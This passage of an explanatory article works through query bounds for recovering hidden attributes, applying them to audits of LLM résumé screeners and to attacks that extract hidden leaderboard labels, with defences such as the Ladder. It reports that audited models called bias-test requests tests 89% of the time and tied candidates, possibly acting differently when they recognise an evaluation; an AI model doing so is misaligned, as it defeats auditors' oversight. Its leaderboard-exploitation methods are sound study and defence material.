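The auditor saves more comparisons by postponing the tied pairs. A tie leaves only one unknown, which of the pair's two answers is wrong. The auditor can then change one answer from each of two tied pairs. The score again rises by two, falls by two or stays the same, with the same probabilities as before. If it stays the same, one unknown remains for the two pairs together, and the auditor can combine it with another in the next round. The rounds take n/2, n/8, n/32 and so on comparisons on average, for a total of 2n/3. For n = 1,024 this is about 683, close to the lower bound of 647. Each comparison now yields 1.5 bits, out of a maximum of 1.58 for three possible outcomes.

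These strategies all track which attributes are still undetermined. Many general-purpose search methods do not. Random Local Search, which Doerr and Winzen use as an example, changes one randomly chosen attribute at a time and keeps the result unless it is worse. It often tests attributes that are already right, so finding the last few wrong ones takes many queries. On average it needs on the order of n log n queries, or about 7,000 for n = 1,024. An auditor who ran such a search would need almost seven times as many queries as one who tested the attributes in order.

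### When the interface hides ties

Doerr and Winzen's strategy relies on the auditor seeing which inputs tie. An interface might instead list all inputs in strict order and break ties arbitrarily. The 1,330 random applications would then occupy 1,330 separate places, and the auditor couldn't tell from the list where one count ends and the next begins.

Neither Doerr and Winzen's theorem nor Doerr and Lengler's results cover such an interface. Doerr and Lengler allow arbitrary tie-breaking, but in their setting the search strategy breaks the ties when it decides which inputs to keep. Carola Doerr warns that even in that setting, different tie-breaking rules can lead to different query counts.

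For equal weights, however, the ladder also works without visible ties. Changing one answer moves the score by one, so two applications that differ in an odd number of answers cannot have the same score. Every second rung differs from a new application in an odd number of answers, and the auditor, who knows every application, can tell which rungs these are. The new application falls strictly between two consecutive rungs of this kind, whose scores are two apart, so its score must be the value in between.

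Suppose the new application lands between the rungs for 60 and 61. It must have tied with one of them, and the interface broke the tie by placing it just above rung 60 or just below rung 61. Only one of these rungs differs from it in an even number of answers, and that rung has the same score.

The ladder strategy therefore takes about 390 queries whether or not the interface shows ties. Without ties, the lower bound rises only slightly, from 160 queries to 171, because q inputs have q! possible orderings and 171 is the smallest q for which q! exceeds 2^1,024.

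Hidden ties matter more under comparison feedback. If the auditor changes two answers and the new application ranks higher, the score may have risen by two or stayed the same. The pair strategies then fail, and the auditor must go back to changing one attribute at a time.

| Feedback for n = 1,024 | Lower bound | Strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match count | 114 | 220 |
| Full ranking, ties visible | 160 | about 390 |
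| Full ranking, ties broken arbitrarily | 171 | about 390 |
| One comparison per query, ties visible | 647 | about 683 on average |
| One comparison per query, ties broken arbitrarily | 1,024 | 1,024 |

The last two rows of the table give the number of comparisons. The strategies for counts and rankings choose at least some applications at random and have a small chance of failing. If one fails, the auditor can send more applications.

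The odd-or-even argument needs equal weights and exact scores. If a random error could move a score by one, the auditor would no longer know which scores can tie.

### When only a few earlier inputs are visible

Many search methods remember only a few of the inputs they have tried. Droste, Jansen and Wegener conjectured that a strategy that remembers just one earlier input and its match count needs order n log n queries. *Playing Mastermind With Constant-Size Memory* (Doerr and Winzen, 2011) disproved this by showing that, under count feedback, such a strategy can succeed with order n/log n queries.

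The method is easier to follow with two remembered inputs. The strategy solves the string in blocks of about √n positions. It uses one input to try random values in the current block, and the bits of the other to record the values already tried and, in binary, their scores. Each update to this record takes an extra query, because the strategy can only remember inputs that it has sent. This roughly doubles the number of queries but does not change the order of growth.

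The order of growth stays the same if a strategy sees only rankings but remembers everything, or if it remembers only one input but sees exact counts. Doerr and Lengler showed that the two restrictions together raise the number of queries to order n. With one remembered input, a ranking is only a comparison. The strategy can also store less information, because it keeps the n bits of an input but no score.

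Doerr and Lengler's lower bound for this case is n − 1 queries on average, even though the strategy can see ties. That is higher than the n/log₂ 3 for an auditor who writes everything down, because a strategy with so little memory cannot make full use of three possible answers. After each query, it retains only the choice between keeping the old input and moving to the new one, which carries at most one bit of the answer.

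With two remembered inputs, n + 1 queries are enough. Doerr and Lengler's strategy starts with one application that has every attribute set to no and another that has only the first set to yes. The lower-ranked one must be wrong on the first attribute, since the two differ nowhere else. The next query corrects that attribute in the lower-ranked application and also changes its second attribute from no to yes. The two remembered applications now differ only on the second attribute, so their ranking shows which value is correct. The strategy repeats this step for each remaining attribute. It does not need to store its progress, because the position where the two applications differ shows which attribute is being tested.

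Remembering one input is also enough for order n queries, though the strategy is more complicated. If the strategy must always keep the better of the two inputs, Doerr and Lengler show that order n queries are still enough, but with a small chance of failure. They show only that the average number of queries under this rule is between order n and order n log n.

A human auditor keeps a log, so the limits on memory do not apply directly. But an interface may show each new input next to only a few others, which limits the information in each answer in much the same way. If the auditor can see how a new application ranks among ten earlier ones, there are at most 21 possible answers. Recovering 1,024 attributes then takes at least 234 queries, however good the auditor's records are. For strategies that remember m inputs, Doerr and Lengler prove that the number of queries is proportional to n/log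 m, if m is large enough compared with (log n)². Squaring the number of visible inputs therefore roughly halves the number of queries.

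## A ranking model whose attributes carry unequal weight

The ranking strategies for equal weights rely on every attribute being worth one point. An employer may care far more about a licence than about a career break, and such differences can remove most of what the auditor can learn from a ranking. In the extreme case, the employer sorts applicants by the most important attribute, breaks ties with the second, and continues down the list, as a dictionary orders words letter by letter.

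Theorists write this rule as the binary-value function. The least important attribute is worth 1 point, the next 2, then 4, 8 and so on, and an application's score is the sum of the points for the attributes on which it matches z. Each attribute is worth one point more than all the less important ones combined (8 against 4 + 2 + 1 = 7), so a mismatch on one attribute outweighs matches on all the less important ones.

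### What exact scores give away

If the auditor sees exact scores and knows each attribute's weight, one query is enough. In binary, the score has a 1 for every attribute that matches and a 0 for every attribute that doesn't. With weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, for example, a score of 11 (8 + 2 + 1) means that only the 4-point attribute doesn't match.

An auditor who doesn't know the order of the weights can see that the 8-point attribute matches but can't tell which attribute it is. Doerr and Winzen solve this by repeated halving. The auditor changes half of the answers and checks which binary digits of the score change, since those digits belong to the changed attributes.

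Suppose there are four attributes, z = 1011, and the weights are 2, 8, 1 and 4, which the auditor doesn't know. The application 0000 scores 8, or 1000 in binary. Changing the first two answers gives 1100, which scores 2, or 0010. The digits for 8 and 2 have changed, so those weights belong to the first two attributes. Changing the first and third answers of 0000 gives 1010, which scores 11, or 1011. The digits for 2 and 1 have changed, so those weights belong to the first and third attributes. The first attribute was changed both times, so its weight is 2. The second therefore has weight 8, the third 1 and the fourth 4. Since 0000 scored 8, it matched z only on the second attribute, so z has a 0 in second place and a 1 everywhere else.

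With 1,024 attributes the method takes 11 queries, one to start and ten halvings. Submitting z brings the total to 12, which is Doerr and Winzen's bound of ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 2.

### A comparison shows only the heaviest difference

An auditor who sees only which of two applications ranks higher learns the preferred value of just one attribute, the heaviest on which the two differ. The applications have the same answers on every heavier attribute, so they earn the same points there. On this attribute, one matches z and the other doesn't. The lighter attributes cannot make up the gap, so the application that matches z ranks higher.

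A ranking of t applications contains t(t − 1)/2 comparisons, but Doerr and Winzen proved that these comparisons have at most t − 1 different deciding positions, so most of them are redundant. If each comparison revealed a different bit, 46 applications would be enough for 1,024 attributes.

As an example of the repetition, suppose the weights are 8, 4, 2 and 1 from left to right and the applications are 1100, 1010 and 0110.

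| Pair | Heaviest attribute on which they differ |
|---|---|
| 1100 and 1010 | second |
| 1100 and 0110 | first |
| 1010 and 0110 | first |

Suppose 1010 ranks first, 1100 second and 0110 last. The top two strings first differ in their second bit, so the second bit of z is 0. Since 1100 beats 0110, the first bit of z is 1. The remaining pair only confirms this. The last two bits are still unknown, because 1000, 1001, 1010 and 1011 would all have produced this ranking.

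The general proof adds the applications one at a time and shows that each creates at most one new deciding position. Let N be the application being added. Among the earlier applications, let C be the one that agrees with N furthest down the order of weights, and let p be the heaviest attribute on which N and C differ. Let E be any other earlier application.

- If E differs from C on something heavier than p, then E differs from N at the same place, because N and C agree on everything heavier than p. The pair E and C had already put that position on the list.
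- If E agrees with C on everything heavier than p, then E agrees with N there too. E cannot agree with N any further, since C was the closest match, so E and N first differ at p.

Either way, N can add only the position p. One application has no deciding positions, so t applications have at most t − 1.

The proof works for any set of applications, so choosing them adaptively doesn't help. After t queries the auditor knows at most t − 1 bits of z, and every string with those bits would have produced the same ranking, so at least 2^(n−t+1) candidates remain. Identifying z therefore takes at least n + 1 queries. Changing one attribute at a time takes exactly that many, so the lower and upper bounds match. For n = 1,024, the auditor needs 1,025 queries.

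Doerr and Winzen's own lower bound is an average of more than n − 1 queries until the auditor submits z. Lucky guesses lower this average very little, because the chance of hitting z is at most 1/2 at query n, 1/4 at query n − 1, and so on.

### Why counting answers falls short here

The counting argument gives a bound of only 171 queries for the same problem, about a sixth of the true number. This is the same bound as for equal weights with hidden ties, because two different applications never tie under the binary-value function.

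The counting argument allows for all t! orders of t applications, but at most 2^(t−1) of them can occur, so each query yields about one bit however long the ranking has grown. For example, three applications have six conceivable orders, but 0110 can never rank between 1100 and 1010 because it differs from both in the heaviest attribute, which leaves four. Droste, Jansen and Wegener had earlier obtained a lower bound of order n/log n for this function. To raise it to order n, Doerr and Winzen had to consider how the score is built, which the counting argument does not use.

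| Queries to identify z, n = 1,024 | Exact scores | Full ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 114 to 220 | 160 to about 390 |
| Doubling weights, order known | 1 | 1,025 |
| Doubling weights, order unknown | at most 11 | 1,025 |

Lopsided weights help an auditor who sees scores but hurt one who sees only rankings. They also make seeing a full ranking for each query no more useful than seeing a single comparison.

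An auditor who knows only that each match adds some positive number of points has to allow for the doubling case, so no ranking strategy can guarantee success in fewer than 1,025 queries. Changing one attribute at a time always succeeds within 1,025 queries.

### Weights in a real screening model

Weights of this kind occur on a small scale. Roy and colleagues estimated how many points each model in their study deducts when a résumé lacks one required qualification. For a mid-level backend engineer, GPT-OSS-120B deducted 19.55 points for missing database skills, 10.71 for missing experience with programming interfaces and 3.68 for missing automated testing. The first deduction is larger than the other two combined. If the deductions are additive, this model follows the dictionary rule when it ranks résumés that differ only in those three qualifications.

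They give such estimates for two jobs and four models, and in four of the eight combinations each qualification outweighs all the lesser ones combined. That proportion is unremarkable, since three weights drawn uniformly at random between zero and some maximum have this property half the time. A score in whole numbers from 0 to 100 also allows at most six such attributes, because 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 is 63 and a seventh would bring the total to 127. The weights in a model with dozens of attributes probably lie somewhere between equal and doubling, but an auditor who sees only the model's rankings cannot know in advance where.

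### An audit that changes qualifications

In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) applied small changes of this kind to résumés and recorded which version a model chose. They collected 186 job descriptions and, for each one, had Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write a résumé that met exactly the required qualifications. They removed one, two or three required qualifications, or added one, two or three preferred ones, and showed pairs of résumés in random order to nine models released in 2024 and 2025. Each model could pick a candidate or abstain.

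When the résumés differed by one qualification, Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better one in 87% of the pairs written by Claude and 93% of those written by Gemini. Llama 3.3 70B did so in 44% and 50%. When the résumés differed by three qualifications, the figures rose to 99% on both sets for Claude Sonnet 4, and to 76% and 88% for Llama 3.3 70B. Most errors were abstentions, which made up 93% of the median model's errors, although Llama 3.1 8B chose the weaker candidate in 65% of its errors.

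In the idealised comparison, a tie means the two scores are equal. Here the scores often differ despite an abstention, so an abstention doesn't show that the model ignores the attribute. Changing three qualifications at once makes an answer more likely, but the auditor then can't tell which of the three produced it.

When the model does choose, the auditor learns the direction of the preference but not its relative size, because one résumé in each pair has every qualification that the other has. To find out whether database skills matter more than testing, the auditor needs a pair in which one candidate lacks database skills and the other lacks testing. An auditor who already knows z and sees full rankings can compare all the attributes at once by sending 1,024 applications, each with a different single wrong answer. The ranking then puts the attributes in order of weight, with the application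 that gets the heaviest attribute wrong at the bottom.

The original n + 1 queries determine z but not always the order of the weights, although Carola Doerr's survey states that they determine both. Even with two attributes, if z is 11 and the auditor sends 00, 10 and 11, each application ranks above the one before, whichever attribute is heavier. To find the heavier attribute, the auditor would also have to send 01 and see whether it ranks above or below 10.

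Castleman and colleagues seem to overstate their case when they argue that correct choices between pairs guarantee a coherent ranking of a whole pool. Their definition of a correct choice covers only pairs in which both candidates have the same relevant qualifications, or one has all of the other's and more. A model could choose correctly in every such pair and still pick a database expert over a tester, a tester over an interface programmer, and an interface programmer over a database expert. These choices would form a cycle, so the auditor would have no ranking to recover.

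### When one attribute changes the effect of another

All the query counts so far assume that z is the same whatever the rest of the application contains. This is weaker than assuming that the score is a sum of points for each attribute. As Doerr notes, changing one attribute at a time takes n + 1 queries for any score that rises whenever an application gains a match, even if the size of the gain depends on the other attributes. The method fails when the other attributes change which value of an attribute raises the score.

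In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) looked for such effects with a full factorial design, which includes every possible combination of attribute values. They built 10,800 profiles of freelance developers and 16 project descriptions, and had Gemini 2.0 Flash rate the probability of hiring for each of the 172,800 pairings three times on a ten-point scale. Too little experience lowered the score by 2.25 points, having no reputation on the platform by 1.2, and unrelated skills by 0.7.

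A sum of separate effects accounted for 90% of the variation in the scores. Allowing for interactions raised this to 93%, so the interactions were mostly minor, but at least one reversed a preference. Replacing a European male name with an Arabic one lowered the score by 0.026 points when everything else matched the project. However, the penalty for too little experience was 0.071 points smaller for Arabic names, so the same change of name raised the score by about 0.045 points for candidates who had too little experience but otherwise matched. An auditor would therefore find a penalty for Arabic names if the test used only strong profiles, but an advantage if it used only these inexperienced candidates. Averaged over all profiles, the effect was 0.001 points and not statistically significant. These differences are tiny and detectable only across thousands of scores, but larger reversals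 would mislead an auditor in the same way.

In a more dramatic example from Roy and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120B scored the complete résumés of "Pooja Nadar" and "Pooja Duraisamy" equally, at 85. With two qualifications removed, the scores were 55 and 78. Changing the surname only on the complete résumé would have shown no difference in score. Roy and colleagues picked out this pair after the experiment and found no significant overall effect of surname group, so the gap may be chance variation, but the example shows how much can depend on the starting résumé.

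For some attributes, a higher value can either help or hurt a candidate. Gemini 2.0 Flash marked freelancers down for charging more than the client's daily rate and also for charging less, sometimes with the explanation that a low rate might indicate limited experience. An auditor would therefore find that raising the rate improves a freelancer's ranking if the starting rate is low, but worsens it if the starting rate is high.

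Checking whether changing one attribute reverses the direction of another's effect takes many queries. After changing each of 1,024 attributes separately from the same starting application, the auditor needs another query for each of the 523,776 pairs. Combinations of three or more attributes would still be unchecked. A full factorial design tests every combination, but it needs 1,024 applications for only ten yes/no attributes.

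Even then, rankings reveal only part of how a model scores applications. Suppose an application scores 1 with neither of two attributes right, 2 with only the first right, 3 with only the second right and 6 with both right. The first attribute doubles the score and the second triples it. A model that added the attributes' effects instead, giving 0, 1, 2 and 3 points, would rank every application the same way. No number of rankings can distinguish the two models, but the four exact scores would.

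### Attributes that change together

The auditor may also be unable to change one attribute without changing another. Hoffmann and colleagues had this problem with platform reputation, which combined completed projects, ratings and a badge. A freelancer with no completed projects cannot have a rating or a badge, so the study used five realistic combinations instead of varying each part separately. Testing the effect of a badge on a newcomer would require inventing an impossible candidate.

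Names cause a less visible version of the problem. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, point out that names suggest social class as well as race, and their own design cannot separate the two. Removing the name doesn't isolate the attribute either. *Beyond the Name* (2026) found that the prose of a résumé without identifying fields still supports substantial guesses about the applicant's ethnic background, even when the languages listed are the same. An auditor who swaps only the name may therefore create a résumé whose name and prose suggest different ethnic backgrounds.

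When an auditor deletes a qualification from a résumé, the wording changes too, and either change may alter the ranking. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) tested the effect of wording by rewriting the résumés of 102 synthetic candidates in 17 occupations without changing their competence. Even the models that were best at recognising stronger candidates reversed a large fraction of their decisions. To separate the two effects, the auditor needs several rewrites of each version, which multiplies the number of queries.

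### The other candidates in the pool

Changing an attribute changes an applicant's rank only if it moves their score past a competitor's. Suppose the change raises the score from 70 to 74. The applicant's rank stays the same if the competitors score 60 and 80, but rises three places if they score 71, 72 and 73. The auditor can avoid this dependence on competitors by putting both versions of the applicant in the same pool, provided that the model scores each version as it would alone.

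Language models may weigh attributes differently when they compare candidates side by side. When Hoffmann and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to rank profiles instead of scoring them separately, skills and demographic characteristics gained weight. A direction found from single scores may therefore not hold in a ranking.

Vohra and Ravikiran had a different difficulty when both versions were in the same pool. As part of an audit of 40,726 requests, they had five models rank fictitious applicants four at a time, with ties allowed. When the four profiles differed only in a name associated with a racial group, the models tied all four applicants every time. They did the same when only a hobby or a neighbourhood differed. When asked what such a request was for, without suggested answers, the models called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. The ties could mean that names don't affect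 these models' rankings, or that the models treat otherwise identical applications equally when they recognise a test.

Other sets avoided ties by mixing profiles of different quality, with names balanced across quality levels and positions. In hiring, after an extension to 750 sets, the average difference between Black and White names was 0.008 of a position (95% confidence interval −0.044 to 0.060). This is good evidence against a large effect on these rankings. But a ranking mainly reflects the differences that carry the most weight, and these applicants differed in quality as well as name. A preference too weak to outweigh any of those quality gaps would not change the ranking, although it might still decide between two equally qualified applicants.

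Position in the list also affected the result. Applicants listed first gained 0.11 of a position, at least as much as any demographic effect that Vohra and Ravikiran measured on the same outcome. Roy and colleagues' four models, by contrast, were most likely to pick the strongest of four candidates when that candidate came last. The two audits used different models and instructions, so an auditor cannot assume a standard correction. Roy and colleagues therefore tested all 24 orders of each set of four. Rotating the list so that every candidate appears once in each position takes four queries, still four times as many as the idealised ranking requires.

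## Competition leaderboards and their hidden test labels

In a machine learning competition, the organisers publish test inputs but withhold the correct answers, called labels. Contestants submit a guess for every label, and a public leaderboard shows their scores. If the labels are yes/no, they form a hidden bit string z, and each submission is a query. Many leaderboards report accuracy, the share of labels that a submission gets right. Multiplying accuracy by n, the number of labels, gives the number of matches, so accuracy is equivalent to count feedback. In *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries*, Acharya and Suresh (2019) use this equivalence to work out how far repeated submissions can inflate a score.

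The contestant is in the auditor's position, and the idealised assumptions hold better here than in hiring because contestants can set each guess independently, the scoring is exact, and the labels don't change. To recover 1,024 labels, a contestant therefore needs at least 114 submissions, and 256 are enough with Lindström's coin-weighing scheme. One competition on the platform Kaggle has a limit of five submissions a day, so 256 submissions would take 52 days. The contestant doesn't have to train a model or even look at the test inputs.

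Rounding accuracy to a whole percentage raises the lower bound from 114 to 154. For submissions written in advance, the bound rises from 203 to about 380, because nearly all their scores fall within a few points of 50%. Rounding doesn't prevent recovery, though, because a contestant whose accuracy is at a rounding boundary can still see the effect of changing one guess.

Most competitions also leave some test labels out of the public score. Hugging Face's *Understanding the leaderboard* describes the usual arrangement, in which every submission gets a public and a private score, contestants see only the public one until the end, and the private one decides the final ranking. Contestants usually don't know which labels count towards the public score. If 4,000 out of 12,000 do, the counting argument shows that finding their positions and values takes at least 1,255 submissions, compared with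 335 if the positions are known. More importantly, the public scores don't depend on the private labels, so no number of submissions can reveal them.

### Scores that carry more than a count

Some competitions ask for probabilities and publish the log-loss, which is the average logarithm of the probabilities a contestant gave to the correct labels, with the sign reversed, so lower is better. Contestants can control how much each label affects the score by submitting more or less extreme probabilities, which they cannot do when the score is accuracy, because every label then counts equally. If every combination of labels produces a different log-loss, one exact score reveals them all, as it did for the screening model with doubling weights.

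*Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores* (Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2021) does this with prime numbers. The contestant assigns a different prime p to each label and submits p/(p + 1) as the probability that the label is 1. For five labels and the primes 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11, the probabilities are 2/3, 3/4, 5/6, 7/8 and 11/12. If the labels are 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, the probabilities given to the correct labels are 1/3, 3/4, 5/6, 1/8 and 11/12, and their product is 165/6,912. The contestant can calculate this product from the log-loss and knows the denominator in advance, since it is 3 × 4 × 6 × 8 × 12. The numerator is 165 = 3 × 5 × 11, so the second, third and fifth labels are 1.

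The products soon become too large for ordinary computer arithmetic. In simulations by Aggarwal and colleagues, the method reliably recovered up to 10 labels from one score, but it never recovered the whole string when there were more than 47. They therefore recovered five labels at a time and set the probabilities for the others to one half, which adds a known amount to the score. With 5,000 queries they recovered all 25,000 labels of a set of film reviews.

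Whitehill (2017), in *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, used a similar method in a live competition where the task was to sort 512 cervical images into three categories. Whitehill probed up to six images per submission, choosing probabilities so that all 729 possible label combinations gave distinguishable scores, but could not find probabilities that worked for seven. After 98 submissions Whitehill had every label and a log-loss of zero, and ranked fourth out of 848 without training a model. The final ranking used a larger test set, and Whitehill fell to 225th.

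Six three-way labels contain 9.5 bits. A contestant who wrote every submission in advance would have learned about 5.5 bits from an accuracy score, and so would have needed at least 149 submissions.

Rounding matters more here than for accuracy, because small differences between scores encode the labels. Whitehill simulated 2,048 items, of which an unknown 512 counted toward the score. With scores to five decimals, the method got 93.6% of the counted labels right on average. The average fell to 78.7% with four decimals, 59.4% with three, 47.8% with two and 38.8% with one, not far above the 33.3% expected from guessing.

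Adding noise to the scores is a less reliable defence. Aggarwal and colleagues showed that if the noise has a known maximum, a contestant can choose probabilities so extreme that the possible scores lie further apart than the noise can move them. Competitions often prevent this by raising any probability below a floor, such as 10⁻¹⁵, to that floor.

### Squared error

Competitions that predict numbers often use root-mean-squared error, the square root of the average squared difference between guess and label. Xie (2018), in *Attack RMSE Leaderboard*, shows how to turn it into a weighted sum of the labels. The contestant submits all zeros, which gives the sum of the squared labels. From then on, the error of any submission reveals the sum of guess times label over all items, because

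sum of (guess × label) = ½ (sum of guesses² + sum of labels² − sum of squared errors).

If the labels are whole numbers from 0 to c − 1, the contestant next submits 1, c, c², c³ and so on. The labels are then the digits of the weighted sum in base c, read from right to left. For the yes/no labels 1, 0, 1, 1 and the submission 1, 2, 4, 8, the squared errors add up to 0 + 4 + 9 + 49 = 62. The formula gives ½ (85 + 3 − 62) = 13, which is 1101 in binary, so the labels are 1, 0, 1, 1.

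One extra score is therefore enough in principle, but the powers of c soon exceed what a computer can store, so Xie suggests recovering the labels in segments. Xie uses a Kaggle competition on restaurant revenue as an example and assumes that every label is 0 or 1. That is probably a mistake, since revenue is an amount of money, but the method is sound.

Rounding to five decimals limits the information in each score more tightly. However large the submitted numbers are, changing yes/no labels can move the root-mean-squared error by at most 1, so a submission has only about 100,000 possible scores, or 16.6 bits. Log-loss with a floor of 10⁻¹⁵ ranges from 0 to 34.5, which allows 21.7 bits. With 1,024 labels, a contestant who doubles the weight from one label to the next can learn 12 labels from each submission under either score.

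### Ranks and notices of improvement

A leaderboard could show only ranks, not scores. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (Zheng, 2015) describes how a contestant with two accounts can still recover every label by changing one label of a guess at a time. Each account's rank depends on its best submission so far, so the contestant changes one label in the best guess and submits the result from the lower-ranked account. If that account overtakes the other, the change was right. Otherwise it was wrong. Recovering 1,024 labels this way takes 1,025 submissions.

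A single account is enough if the leaderboard announces whether each submission beats the contestant's previous best.

| Feedback on 1,024 yes/no labels | Submissions needed, at least | Known strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Log-loss, five decimals, floor of 10⁻¹⁵ | 48 | 86 |
| Root-mean-squared error, five decimals | 62 | 86 |
| Exact accuracy | 114 | 220, or 256 with easy decoding |
| Ranking of every submission | 160 | about 390 |
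| Improved or not | 1,025 | 1,025 |

The fourth row would require a new account for each submission, since leaderboards normally list only an account's best result.

### Raising a score by majority vote

A contestant can get a high public score without learning every label. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that uses only one bit from each score. The contestant submits random guesses and keeps those that get at least half the labels right. For the final submission, the contestant gives each label the majority answer among the kept guesses.

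Each kept guess is only slightly better than chance, averaging about 51.3% accuracy with 1,000 labels. But the errors of different guesses are largely independent, so they tend to cancel out in a vote, while the small advantages add up. After k submissions on n labels, the vote's accuracy exceeds one half by an amount on the order of √(k/n).

Zheng ran a more efficient version on 1,000 labels. Instead of discarding a guess that scored below one half, Zheng reversed all its answers, which put it above one half. Within 1,000 submissions the score rose from 0.5 to 0.8, close to the 0.79 predicted by a normal approximation.

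The same number of exact scores would have been more than enough to recover every label. The table compares Zheng's vote with a strategy that uses coin weighing to recover as many of the 1,000 labels as possible from exact scores and guesses the rest.

| Submissions used for information | Accuracy by majority vote | Accuracy by recovering labels |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 55% | 53% (54 labels known) |
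| 101 | 60% | 66% (319 labels known) |
| 256 | 66% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 79% | 100% |

With few submissions, a slight advantage on every label raises the score more than certainty about a few labels, but with more submissions, recovering labels exactly raises it more. Acharya and Suresh found the same two regimes for labels with m classes. With k submissions and n labels, the best possible gain over random guessing is the larger of √(k/(mn)) and k/n, up to logarithmic factors. More classes therefore make a small number of submissions less useful. They also showed that choosing submissions adaptively does not increase this gain by more than logarithmic factors.

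Rounding does little to stop the vote, which depends only on whether each score is above or below one half. Blum and Hardt proved that the vote works whenever the published scores are accurate to within 1/√n. For 1,000 labels that is about 0.03, so rounding to whole percentages is precise enough. Kaggle rounded to 0.00001 at the time, which is finer than 1/√n for any test set of up to ten billion labels.

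The attack also works when only some labels count toward the public score and the contestant doesn't know which. In a simulation with 12,000 labels, Blum and Hardt raised the score on the 4,000 public ones while accuracy on the other 8,000 stayed near one half.

### Limits on submissions

Organisers usually respond by limiting the number of submissions. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) describes CodaLab, Codabench and EvalAI, open-source competition platforms that keep the labels on a server and let organisers set quotas. On the forum of DrivenData, a competition site, a user named Motoki asked why a competition allowed only three submissions every seven days. The reply was that the limit prevents overfitting to the leaderboard, which happens when contestants tune their models to the particular test labels instead of the task.

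Such a quota prevents a contestant from recovering the labels from accuracy scores, since the 256 submissions needed would take more than a year and a half. It is less effective against small gains. In eight weeks a contestant could make 24 submissions, enough to raise the accuracy of a random guess on 1,000 labels to about 55%. Even a much smaller gain could decide the order at the top of a leaderboard, although this one would hardly matter at the bottom.

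Kaggle has also withheld the test inputs in some competitions, according to Packt's *Snooping on the leaderboard*. Contestants then cannot choose the guess for a particular item. They could still submit programs that give each unseen input an arbitrary but repeatable answer, and a majority vote over many such programs would raise the score as before. Acharya and Suresh extend their results to unknown inputs.

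### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's defence, the Ladder, limits what a contestant can learn from each submission. The organiser chooses a step size, such as 0.01. If a submission beats the contestant's best published score by more than the step, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded to a multiple of the step. Otherwise the published score stays the same.

This helps the majority vote little, because only guesses that set a record are useful and each record makes the next one less likely. Of k random submissions, only on the order of log k set a record.

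The general guarantee comes from a counting argument. With step size η, the published score can change only about 1/η times, so a short list of when it changed, and to what, describes everything the contestant has seen. There are relatively few such lists, and each leads to one possible next submission. A large test set is very unlikely to give a misleading score for any one submission fixed in advance, so a large enough test set is probably accurate for all the possible submissions at once.

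A smaller step makes the scores more precise but allows more histories. With the best step size, the published score differs from the contestant's true best performance on fresh data by at most order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), where the number of submissions k appears only inside the logarithm. Blum and Hardt also proved that no method can guarantee an error below order (log k/n)^(1/2). Hardt narrowed the gap between these bounds in *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) with a randomised version whose error shrinks like 1/n^0.4 instead of 1/n^(1/3).

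These guarantees require very large test sets. Zheng estimates that an error of 0.01 takes a million labels, more than most competitions have. That estimate is too low because it omits constants and logarithms. For 1,000 submissions, Zheng's proven inequality needs about 22 million labels to guarantee an error of 0.01 with 95% probability. With 1,000 labels, the smallest error it guarantees is about 0.32. Zheng acknowledges that the Ladder may do much better than its proof guarantees, and it withstood the majority vote in Zheng's simulation with 1,000 labels.

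The Ladder also fails if contestants can open many accounts. A new account has no previous best, so the leaderboard always shows its first score. If a contestant uses a new account for every submission, the Ladder gives no more protection than an ordinary leaderboard. Blum and Hardt suggest avoiding this by comparing new submissions with the scores at each rank instead of with the same account's best.

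Zheng also broke a version that sets the step automatically. This version requires a submission to beat the previous best by more than one standard error, estimated from how the two submissions' errors differ. When the two are almost identical, the threshold is tiny. Correcting one label improves accuracy by 1/n, which equals the threshold and so doesn't count, but correcting two improves it by 2/n, when the threshold is only about 1.4/n. Zheng therefore started with half ones and half zeros and swapped a one with a zero in each submission, changing two labels at a time.

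The Ladder seems to do little harm in normal use. Blum and Hardt applied the automatic version to 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle competition on photo quality, and the rankings barely changed.

### AI agents and multi-task benchmarks

Although deliberate attacks can exploit a leaderboard, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues found little evidence of serious overfitting in practice. Their paper, *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and final results in over a hundred Kaggle competitions. Blum and Hardt suggest that contestants who respond only to clear improvements are in effect following the Ladder.

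AI agents that do machine learning research can make far more submissions than people can. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus develop models for eight datasets. In one condition, the agents learned only whether each model had improved on the best so far. They did as well as or slightly better than agents that saw full scores. On the five classification tasks, where the agents made at most 50 submissions and seven improvements, accuracy on the reused data differed from accuracy on fresh data by no more than 1.9 percentage points.

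The guarantee depends on those two limits. Together they allow about 16 million possible histories, so an agent can learn at most 24 bits about thousands of labels. Without them, an agent able to set each answer separately could recover every label from the same yes/no replies, using one submission per label.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies similar restrictions to agents that repeatedly modify a system and keep the versions that score better. The agent learns only which modification, if any, the evaluator accepted. The evaluator requires stronger evidence as the search continues, to account for every history of decisions that could have led to the current proposal. In tests of 200 rounds on a classification task, up to 20.7% of the modifications accepted under other methods brought no real improvement. Under the new method, every modification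 accepted in these tests brought a real improvement, and the final systems performed almost as well as the best alternatives.

Benchmarks for language models often publish results on several tasks, which weakens the Ladder's protection. A submission that sets no overall record may still be the best under some weighting of the tasks, so more of the submissions reveal new information. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, proved that the required test set size can grow exponentially with the number of tasks, up to order √k for k submissions, compared with order log k for one task.

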